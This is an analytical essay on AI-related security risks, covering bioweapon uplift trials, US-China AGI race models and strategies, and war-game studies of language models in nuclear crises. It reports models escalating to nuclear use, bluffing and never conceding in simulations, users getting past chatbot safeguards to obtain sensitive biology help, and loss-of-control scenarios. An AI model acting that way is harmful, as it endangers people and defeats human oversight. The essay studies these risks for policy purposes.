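Two kinds of AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. Text models such as Claude and ChatGPT can explain scientific papers, draft plans and suggest why an experiment went wrong, so they would mostly help with planning and the intellectual part of laboratory work. Biological design models are trained on genetic sequences or protein structures and propose new ones, so they could affect the agent's properties. Neither kind supplies materials or does the physical work.

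At a meeting of technical and policy experts described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants emphasised that text models can lower the knowledge barrier for many more people. Others were more concerned that design models may extend what sophisticated actors can do. A government could face either problem without the other.

### Force multiplier or game changer?

If AI is a force multiplier, it makes groups that could already attempt an attack faster or more likely to succeed, and a government can keep watching roughly the same people. If it is a game changer, it enables attacks by people who previously had no chance of carrying one out, or makes possible weapons that nobody could have built before, so a watch list of known groups and suspicious laboratories would miss much of the danger.

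Early tests gave little support to the second view. RAND (2024) had teams of researchers play hostile non-state groups and plan biological attacks, some using a language model and the internet, others using only the internet. Experts rated the viability of the plans, and there was no statistically significant difference between those made with AI and those made without it. The models in that study are now several generations old.

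Developers changed their assessments in 2025. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI concluded in April that its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. In May Anthropic reported a trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, and put the model under stricter safeguards. But such trials were small, some with only eight to ten participants.

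*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, all on a computer and some lasting up to 13 hours. They were about 4.2 times as accurate with a choice of mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that the experts had also taken.

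The comparison with experts is not entirely fair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. Only ten of the novices took the written and multiple-choice tests, and some participants had already evaluated or prompted language models. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices got less out of them than they could have. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier test of practical virology troubleshooting, in which the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

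Results from a real laboratory were quite different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the best models from the same three companies, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus used in gene therapy as the stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

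Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Their clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further before failing. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a higher proportion of AI users reached the step.

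With only nine complete successes, the trial could not detect a moderate effect. Its result for the whole sequence is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to raising it about two and a half times. A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. That analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight. The trial is still strong evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months.

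In 2025, AI appeared to help novices greatly with computer-based tasks but at most modestly in the laboratory. Models have improved a lot since both trials, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the models of late 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers worked on the computer-based trial, argues in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* that frontier models are becoming useful for more of the work, from laboratory troubleshooting to protein redesign.

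### Is laboratory skill still the bottleneck?

Sceptics attribute the difference between the two trials to tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A beginner can read that cells should look healthy without knowing what healthy cells look like. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with an earlier OpenAI model, distinguishes "real uplift" from knowledge for this reason. It describes a large gap between designing a biological threat and making one, especially for people without relevant expertise. The history of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo offers some support for this view. The sect had money and trained scientists, and it killed people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, but it failed to kill anyone with the biological agents it tried.

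Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make the best case against relying on tacit knowledge as a bottleneck. They argue that safety assessments based on it create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also examine past efforts to document how scientists produce contagious viruses. From these cases they list the factors that make a goal-directed technical project succeed, and they argue that text models can describe those factors. If they are right, much of what looks like tacit knowledge can be put into words but had not been written down for beginners.

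One bomb-maker's case shows that a determined amateur can master difficult procedures, but not how many others tried and gave up. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to biology, because living material can die or become contaminated without visible signs.

The laboratory trial lends Brent and McKelvey some unexpected support. Five beginners completed the central tasks without AI, so a small minority could already overcome the skill barrier, at least in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Some of the AI group's failures also had little to do with manual skill. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could correct those mistakes. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, as one would expect if seeing a technique matters more than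 reading about it.

The bottleneck argument also depends on how often the same people have both planning ability and laboratory skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, that 100 of them can work out a sound plan, and that 50 have the laboratory skill to follow one. If the two abilities are unrelated, only about five people have both. An AI system that gave everyone a sound plan would raise that to 50, a tenfold increase, without improving anyone's laboratory skill. But if all 50 skilled people can already plan, the AI system doesn't increase the number who have both. The second case is probably closer to reality, since most people who can work in a laboratory have studied biology. The overlap is unlikely to be complete, though, because a technician may be skilled at laboratory work and have little idea how to design a project.

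The move from chatbots to agents removed much of this obstacle in hacking, but there is no equally simple step in biology. Until laboratories automate much more of their physical work, people will still have to do some of it by hand.

### What biological design models add

Design models have already helped to create viruses, although those in the best-known case infect only bacteria. The Washington Post's *AI just created a working virus* (2025) describes how scientists at Stanford University trained models on the DNA of such viruses, much as a chatbot is trained on text. The models then produced new genomes, from which the researchers built working viruses. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that more recent work on AI-made viruses is a reason to build layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons become "demonstrably effective".

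This work is a long way from creating a human pandemic. The researchers were experts with a laboratory, and they could see at once whether a virus killed the bacteria they grew. Someone designing a human disease would have no comparably quick and safe way to check that it spread between people. Even so, design models can change what a capable team can do. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes tools that can design new proteins, predict how a genetic change will affect an organism and ultimately engineer molecules that have never existed in nature.

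The virus in Viral Uplift is a more plausible product of this kind of AI than of a chatbot advising an amateur, and the most likely user would be a state or a well-funded group. Such users would still need a reason to want the weapon. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises work by Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new national weapons programmes. The scenario's race is therefore less certain than its accident, since several governments or groups would have to decide that a weapon that might infect their own people is worth having, whereas one careless laboratory could cause the accident.

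The line between general-purpose models and specialised design tools is also becoming less clear. If general-purpose models can redesign proteins, as SecureBio argues, someone who could not operate a specialised tool may be able to ask for the same result in plain English, though they would still need a laboratory.

### An accident or an attack

In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise in which senior leaders responded to a deliberate biological attack. O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes the fictional scenario, in which an extremist group uses AI to engineer a new enterovirus that causes more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

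Doctors would need much the same tests, treatments and protective equipment in both scenarios, but the government would have to deal differently with whoever released the virus. After an accident, it wants the laboratory responsible to come forward, because that laboratory knows more about the virus than anyone else and its records could save weeks of research. Threatening severe punishment may do harm by giving the laboratory a reason to stay silent. An attacker will hide in any case and may have more of the virus, so investigators have to find the culprit before a second release. The government may also want to threaten retaliation to deter other attackers. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats attribution as a means of deterrence, since an attacker who expects to remain anonymous has less to fear.

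In the first weeks, nobody may know whether the outbreak is an accident or an attack. Patients' symptoms look the same either way, and a country that has had an accident may deny it. If another government mistakes an accident for an attack, it may retaliate against people who meant no harm. Mistaking an attack for an accident leaves the attacker free to act again. The safest early measures suit both cases: publishing the virus's genetic sequence, treating the sick, preserving evidence, and waiting to name a culprit. The race in Viral Uplift makes waiting harder, because every hostile group has seen from the pandemic what such a virus can do.

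A state without a weapons programme can also cause an accident. CGSR summarises an argument by the biodefence specialist Robert Kadlec that the spread of high-containment laboratories and secretive state-linked research is itself a security problem. The scientists involved may intend only to study a disease, so intelligence about hostile intentions would not reveal this danger, and inspections and safety standards would do more to reduce it.

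### Restricting models or watching people

Developers can restrict a model by training it to refuse certain questions, checking who its users are, or delaying its release. These restrictions affect everybody, including potential attackers unknown to the police, but most of the people affected will be legitimate scientists. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists faster drug discovery and more efficient design of messenger RNA among the technology's benefits, and a filter that blocked every dangerous question would block some of that work. Restrictions can also fail, as the ease with which Zhang and colleagues' novices got sensitive information suggests, and they offer little protection once somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model.

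Focusing on threat actors avoids burdening most scientists, but it requires a government to know whom to watch. Anthropic's disclosures of September 2026 illustrate how hard that is. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, describes five cases in which users concealed their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, the users were scientists whose research could have supported the development of biological weapons. However, much of the same knowledge is useful for vaccines. Hiding one's country is suspicious but not conclusive, since a user may live somewhere Anthropic doesn't serve. Gounder adds that Anthropic blocked the conversations voluntarily and that no legal guardrails protect against such use.

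Restricting access and monitoring users can undermine each other. If a company refuses every doubtful request, a determined user may move to an open-weight model on a private computer, where nobody can see the questions. If the company lets a suspicious conversation continue so that investigators can learn more, it may help the user make a weapon. But a company can monitor users only while it controls the model, so monitoring depends on some restriction of access.

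A policy analysis covered in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) distinguishes lone attackers, whom governments may be able to block by cutting off information and materials, from state programmes, which they mostly have to deter. A state can train or download its own models and already employs biologists, so filters on a commercial chatbot would hardly slow it down. But an isolated amateur with no criminal record may face no other obstacle unless somebody notices them. Small organised groups with some scientific training are the hardest case, because they may be able to manage without the best models and still escape the attention a state programme attracts.

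Controls on materials avoid part of this dilemma. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever AI model the customer used. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues include this screening and laboratory regulation among their preventive measures. The screening will need continual improvement, since SecureBio lists evading it among the tasks at which frontier models are getting better.

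Governments also have to decide when to tighten these controls. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, in addition to voluntary safeguards. Lee (2026), in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, offers a framework in which a design tool that reaches a given capability triggers a policy response agreed in advance.

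How well such a rule works depends on how it measures capability. A trigger based on written tests would have gone off in 2025, when a model outscored nearly all the virologists in the troubleshooting test, but one based on beginners completing laboratory work would not have, because the AI group did no better than the internet group. The laboratory measure is closer to the actual danger, but Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time its results appeared the following February.

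## A race between the United States and China: exercises and strategies

Rival governments can harm each other over AI that nobody has built, whereas hackers and makers of biological weapons need AI that already works. Governments act on what they expect AI to do. If leaders in Washington or Beijing believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a permanent lead, any sign of the rival's progress looks like a coming defeat. They may respond by speeding up their own work, sabotaging the rival's, or attacking before the rival finishes.

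### Why both sides rush

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the race as a single choice that each of two countries makes between a normal pace and an accelerated one. Accelerating means spending less effort on safety. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to develop AGI first, but if either accelerates, both face a more dangerous AGI.

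Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 100 points and coming second is worth nothing. A country that rushes alone has an 80 per cent chance of coming first. If one or both countries rush, the added danger lowers each country's score by 20 points. If both are careful, each has an even chance and expects 50 points. If only one rushes, it expects 80 − 20 = 60 and its rival expects 20 − 20 = 0. If both rush, each expects 50 − 20 = 30.

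Now suppose both governments are wrong about the prize. Whoever comes second catches up within months, so AGI is really worth 50 points to each country regardless of who builds it first.

| Choices | What the US and China expect | What they would really get |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Only the US rushes | 60 and 0 | 30 and 30 |
| Only China rushes | 0 and 60 | 30 and 30 |
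| Both rush | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |

Each government expects to do better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 30 points each. They would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Neither government knows the real payoffs, under which it could gain nothing by rushing.

Abraham and colleagues let countries choose only their speed, but the same mistake can also make an attack look sensible. A careful government that sees its rival rushing expects to end up with nothing, so it would prefer a strike that stopped the rival and left its own country with ten points after the damage of the fighting, even though waiting would actually have given it 30. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give two earlier examples of this reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union,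 and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

In general, both sides rush when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Here A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is the chance that a careful country beats a rushing one, and c is the loss from the added danger. In the example, 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is more than 20. If c were 40, a country could no longer gain by rushing alone, since it would expect 40 points instead of 50. But a country that expected its rival to rush would still rush too. Two governments that feared AGI would therefore still need some way to check on each other.

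Restraint also gets harder as AGI seems closer. In another version of the model, AGI has some chance of arriving each year, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. Careful development may earn more than rushing, perhaps because careful products fail less often. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, an advantage of only about one point a year keeps both sides careful, but at 50 per cent the advantage has to be ten points. Each country can also deter the other from rushing by threatening to rush in response, but only if each can see what the other is doing.

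Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are identical, but the United States and China differ. Abraham and colleagues note some evidence that American policy focuses on building the best models and Chinese policy on spreading their use. Experts at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

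### How much the winner would gain

A first-mover advantage could justify great risks only if it were large and lasting. The most frightening possibility is that AGI would let one country destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a single attack. In RAND's collection with Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks this is very unlikely. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems offline, and an attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. In his view, even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

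If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could survive losing the race, though it might lose markets, allies and influence. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise his nuclear weapons may still strike first.

Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, concludes from this that a faster and more open race might be safer, because she thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on openness, and countries that fear defeat have strong reasons for secrecy. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that Kreps and Brundage describe.

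There may also be no single finish line. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper from July, uses his colleagues' division of the competition into five races:

- to develop AGI;
- to adopt AI throughout the economy;
- to dominate the global market for AI systems;
- to apply AI in the armed forces and intelligence services;
- to avoid a contest in cutting safety that ends in a large-scale disaster.

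Jackson compares the development of AGI to a sprint and its use to a marathon. The country that develops AGI first earns the benefits year by year, and accidents, misuse and social disruption reduce them. Suppose one country earns 100 points a year from advanced AI but loses 60 a year to such harms. Another starts two years later and also earns 100 a year, but loses only 30. Five years after the leader starts, it has gained 200 points in total and the latecomer 210.

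On this view, being good at preventing and recovering from AI accidents is a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure. The argument works if the leader can't use its two-year lead to stop the latecomer from competing at all. Jackson deliberately sets aside the extreme outcomes, so his argument won't persuade someone who expects the winner of the sprint to dominate the world.

### Two Moonshots

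RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, part of the "Day After" series, shows how people reason when they have to advise a president without knowing which of these views is right. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise.

In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A facilitator playing the national security adviser asks what this means for American security and what the president should do. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold it considers to be AGI, and asks for direct government support.

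Players had to decide how much to believe each claim. The Chinese deadline was realistic only if money could overcome whatever was holding AI back, and the American company stood to gain if the government believed its announcement. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly for itself and to have an agreed way of working with AI companies before a crisis.

Many of the players' proposals would have sped up American AI development. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Others considered measures to slow China down, or an understanding with Beijing that would give up some American advantage for long-term human security. Those who worried most about falling behind China favoured obstructing China or speeding up American development, while those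 who worried most about AI safety favoured an understanding.

Participants' advice also depended on how they defined AGI, because the definition affected how much time they thought was left. If AGI means a model that passes a demanding set of tests, the company's announcement changes little right away, and officials have time to check it. But if AGI means a system that can take over AI research, a lead of a few months might keep growing, and waiting for a proper review could be a serious mistake. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

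This finding identifies a disagreement that officials could reduce before a crisis. One way, suggested by the experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, is to define advanced AI by strategically important abilities, such as automating much of research and development or working alone for long periods, instead of by test scores. A shared definition would stop advisers from using the same word for different events, though it would not settle how dangerous AGI is.

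Six runs of one scenario can show which beliefs went with which advice, but not how opinion in a real administration would divide. The first turn also presented the rivalry as a race with a deadline, which may have encouraged players to think about winning.

### Eight futures for world power

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) look beyond the first days of a crisis. They reviewed earlier research, drafted scenarios and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, and sorted them by how concentrated AGI development is and who gains power from it.

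| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One leader** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The New '90s is a future in which the United States wins. The name refers to the decade after the Cold War, when the country had no serious rival. In this future, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of AI development instead of letting the technology spread. Export controls keep China from getting enough computing power, and strict security prevents theft. Other countries fall more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. AGI speeds up research in materials, biology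 and manufacturing, and the American government decides who shares in the benefits.

Mushroom Cloud Computing starts from a similar American lead but follows China's reaction to it. In this scenario, Chinese leaders see the denial of advanced chips as economic strangulation and believe their country is about to fall behind permanently. They may then threaten Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, when its leaders preferred war to decline. They add that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and depends on the world economy, both of which should encourage caution.

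Export controls contribute to dominance in one of these two futures and to war in the other. The futures differ in how China's leaders react, which American policy can influence but not determine. This is a weakness in any plan to win. The New '90s simply assumes that adversaries are too weak to challenge the United States.

In The Corked Bottle, an AI malfunction damages critical infrastructure and frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into their data centres. The United States and China both sign, but both secretly continue development. Because inspections are patchy, each side watches for indirect signs of cheating, such as an unexplained scientific breakthrough or a jump in economic growth. Although both sides break the treaty, it is still useful because it slows development considerably and keeps AGI away from terrorists and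 criminals, but it could collapse at any time.

Pavel and colleagues call the concentration of development perhaps the most crucial factor in the outcome. Their table can't support this, because every outcome appears in both rows. They base the judgement on interviews, and they acknowledge that most of the interviewees were AI experts, who may pay more attention to technology than to politics. The two variables also affect each other; for example, a government that fears war might share AGI with its allies. The eight futures are therefore more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a policy than for predicting its result.

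### Deterring a bid for dominance, or riding out the race

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to stop the race by making it unwinnable. They argue that a country's push for superintelligence endangers its rivals, because the country could either use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project first. They could secretly corrupt a training run, launch an open cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

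Knowing this, no government should dare to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments state clearly how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent to rivals, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also recommend keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening each country's own economy and armed forces.

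*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a way for the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to keep its long-term options open. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient, because an enemy has less reason to strike first if doing so cannot destroy American AI. It would also develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

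The idea of resilience draws on the Cold War. Once each superpower had missile submarines that could survive a first strike and retaliate, its leaders had less need to fire at the first warning. An AI equivalent might include back-up data centres, spare chips and copies of important models stored in several places. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, but combines it with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

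### How the two strategies hold up

A government can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its computers are doing, and the same chips can serve customers or train a superintelligence. Suppose that five of every 100 large training runs are bids for dominance, and that spies detect 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. They would report about 14 bids, of which nine or ten would be ordinary commercial work, so a government that sabotaged every suspected bid would mostly be attacking ordinary companies. Resilience doesn't depend on such judgements, because back-up data centres help against any attacker. But countering a rival's new weapons still requires finding out what they are.

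Sabotage also needs a threshold, and Hendrycks and colleagues list defining one among the hard problems that have no purely technical solution. The clearest candidate in their account is fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. But AI's share of the work could grow from half to nearly all without a clear point at which it crossed the line. The Two Moonshots players could not agree on what AGI was even after a company announced it. A country may cross a vague threshold by accident, but a precise one lets a rival work right up to it. One of the main advantages of the Rideout strategy is that it needs no threshold.

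A country that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI development risks retaliation. A secret attack on a training run is less likely to start a war than a bombing, but the victim may mistake it for a software fault and try again, having learned nothing about the attacker's resolve. If the victim does suspect sabotage, it may blame the wrong country. Bombing a data centre is unmistakably an attack, but the target may be a nuclear power that feels obliged to retaliate. Defences that make attacks fail work even when nobody can identify the attacker.

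The two strategies conflict most directly over dispersed computing. A single successful attack can stop a project that uses one enormous data centre, but if the work is spread evenly over 20 sites, disabling five of them removes only a quarter of the project's computing power. Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy would therefore weaken Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the stand-off would become dangerously unstable. Dispersal offers limited protection, though, because sites that run the same software may share the same flaw, and all 20 may rely on chips from Taiwan.

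A resilient AI ecosystem would also be harder to shut down if the AI itself were the problem. The Ottawa workshop's last resort against a rogue superintelligence was to isolate or destroy the data centre where it ran, and back-up copies in many places would defeat that plan. Any government that built such an ecosystem would need a reliable way to switch everything off that an enemy could not use.

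On balance, the Rideout strategy is safer to adopt, because a country can begin it alone and mistakes about a rival's intentions matter less. However, it mainly removes reasons to attack and largely leaves each side's reasons to rush. Hendrycks and colleagues try to stop the rush, but their method requires governments to judge correctly, under pressure, when to attack a nuclear-armed rival's most valuable industry.

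### Victory without control

People who argue for racing fear what a rival would do if it built AGI first. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bomb.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race carries three dangers: a country may lose it, it may set off a war, or people may lose control of the AI. A state that controlled the first superintelligence might place itself above all others. But if people lost control of it, the superintelligence could take that position instead, and the country that built it would be no better off than its rival.

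Hendrycks and colleagues agree about the danger. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, designing their own successors. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start this process at full speed. They also fear that officials might accept a risk of ten per cent or more to avoid defeat. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million.

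Whether to accept such a risk depends on how much worse losing control would be than losing the race. Suppose that rushing raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent, but also raises the chance that whoever wins loses control from 5 to 20 per cent. The country's chance of a controlled victory rises from 47.5 to 64 per cent, so someone who counts only victories will want to rush. But if a controlled victory scores 100 points, a rival's controlled victory zero and loss of control some negative number, rushing has the higher expected score only if loss of control scores above about −110. Someone who thinks that Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as human extinction might accept those odds, but someone who thinks extinction far worse would not. The players in Two Moonshots disagreed in much the same way.

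Supporters of racing can answer that American caution achieves little if a less careful China builds the same system a year later. This is their strongest argument, but it depends on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could push China into racing too.

### How Beijing describes the danger

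On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (Qing Yuan [青原], 2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

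The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that leaves less time for decisions and could escalate a conflict by mistake. Much of the essay concerns unequal access to AI. It criticises unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls, forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and putting their own security above that of other countries. In this account, American efforts to stay ahead are part of the danger because they destroy the trust needed for cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

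That framing serves China's interests, since the export controls hold back its companies. The essay demands that AI always remain under human control but does not call for slower development. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change in policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

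The essay is still evidence that China's leaders see danger in AI as well as a prize to be won. The Straits Times similarly reported in September, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, neither government has to be tricked or forced into restraint if both come to believe that the shared danger outweighs the advantage of coming first.

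Each government would still need to know that the other was holding back. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. China's short official record adds little detail. Qing Yuan suggests building trust through less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. These projects might make later talks easier, but they would not let either government see what the other was training in its data centres.

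## AI advice in nuclear crises: what simulations show

The agreement that Bessent described, to keep people involved in military decisions, would not keep AI out of a nuclear crisis. AI could give leaders bad advice, or give advice too fast for them to question it. It could find a rival's hidden nuclear weapons, weakening its second-strike capability. An AI-run system could also make an error that looks like an attack, such as a drone misidentifying a warship and firing on it.

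Bad advice is the easiest of these dangers to study because researchers can put language models in charge of fictional countries and record what the models do.

### From the 2024 studies to Payne's tournament

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented nations one simulated day at a time. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Even in games that began without an invasion or cyberattack, the models other than GPT-4 seldom de-escalated.

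*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises another study from that year, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with national security experts in a war game about a US-China crisis. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

Those models are now several generations old. Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London, tested newer ones in longer games that let them bluff, build reputations and remember betrayals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one with far more warheads and the other with a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

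On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game immediately. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out.

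Payne also added accidents. Any action at the nuclear level, even a warning, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into something one to three steps more forceful. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

### How often the models went nuclear

In 95 per cent of the games, a model reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. In 76 per cent, a model threatened a strategic strike, which would destroy cities. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

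| Model | Tactical nuclear use or above | Strategic threat or above | Full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Three games ended in full-scale nuclear war, which Gemini chose in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, but the accident rule turned both into all-out attacks. The first column may slightly overstate actual nuclear use, because some of the levels above a tactical strike are threats.

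News reports concentrated on the 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for signalling, which is much milder. Payne's results include both figures, since both sides also made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games. A critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model acted at or above the tactical level in more than 11 per cent of its moves. The per-move and per-game figures are compatible. An average game had about 31 moves, so if each had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching that level, 96 per cent of games would include at least one that did.

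The absence of concessions is harder to explain away. Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of moves. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

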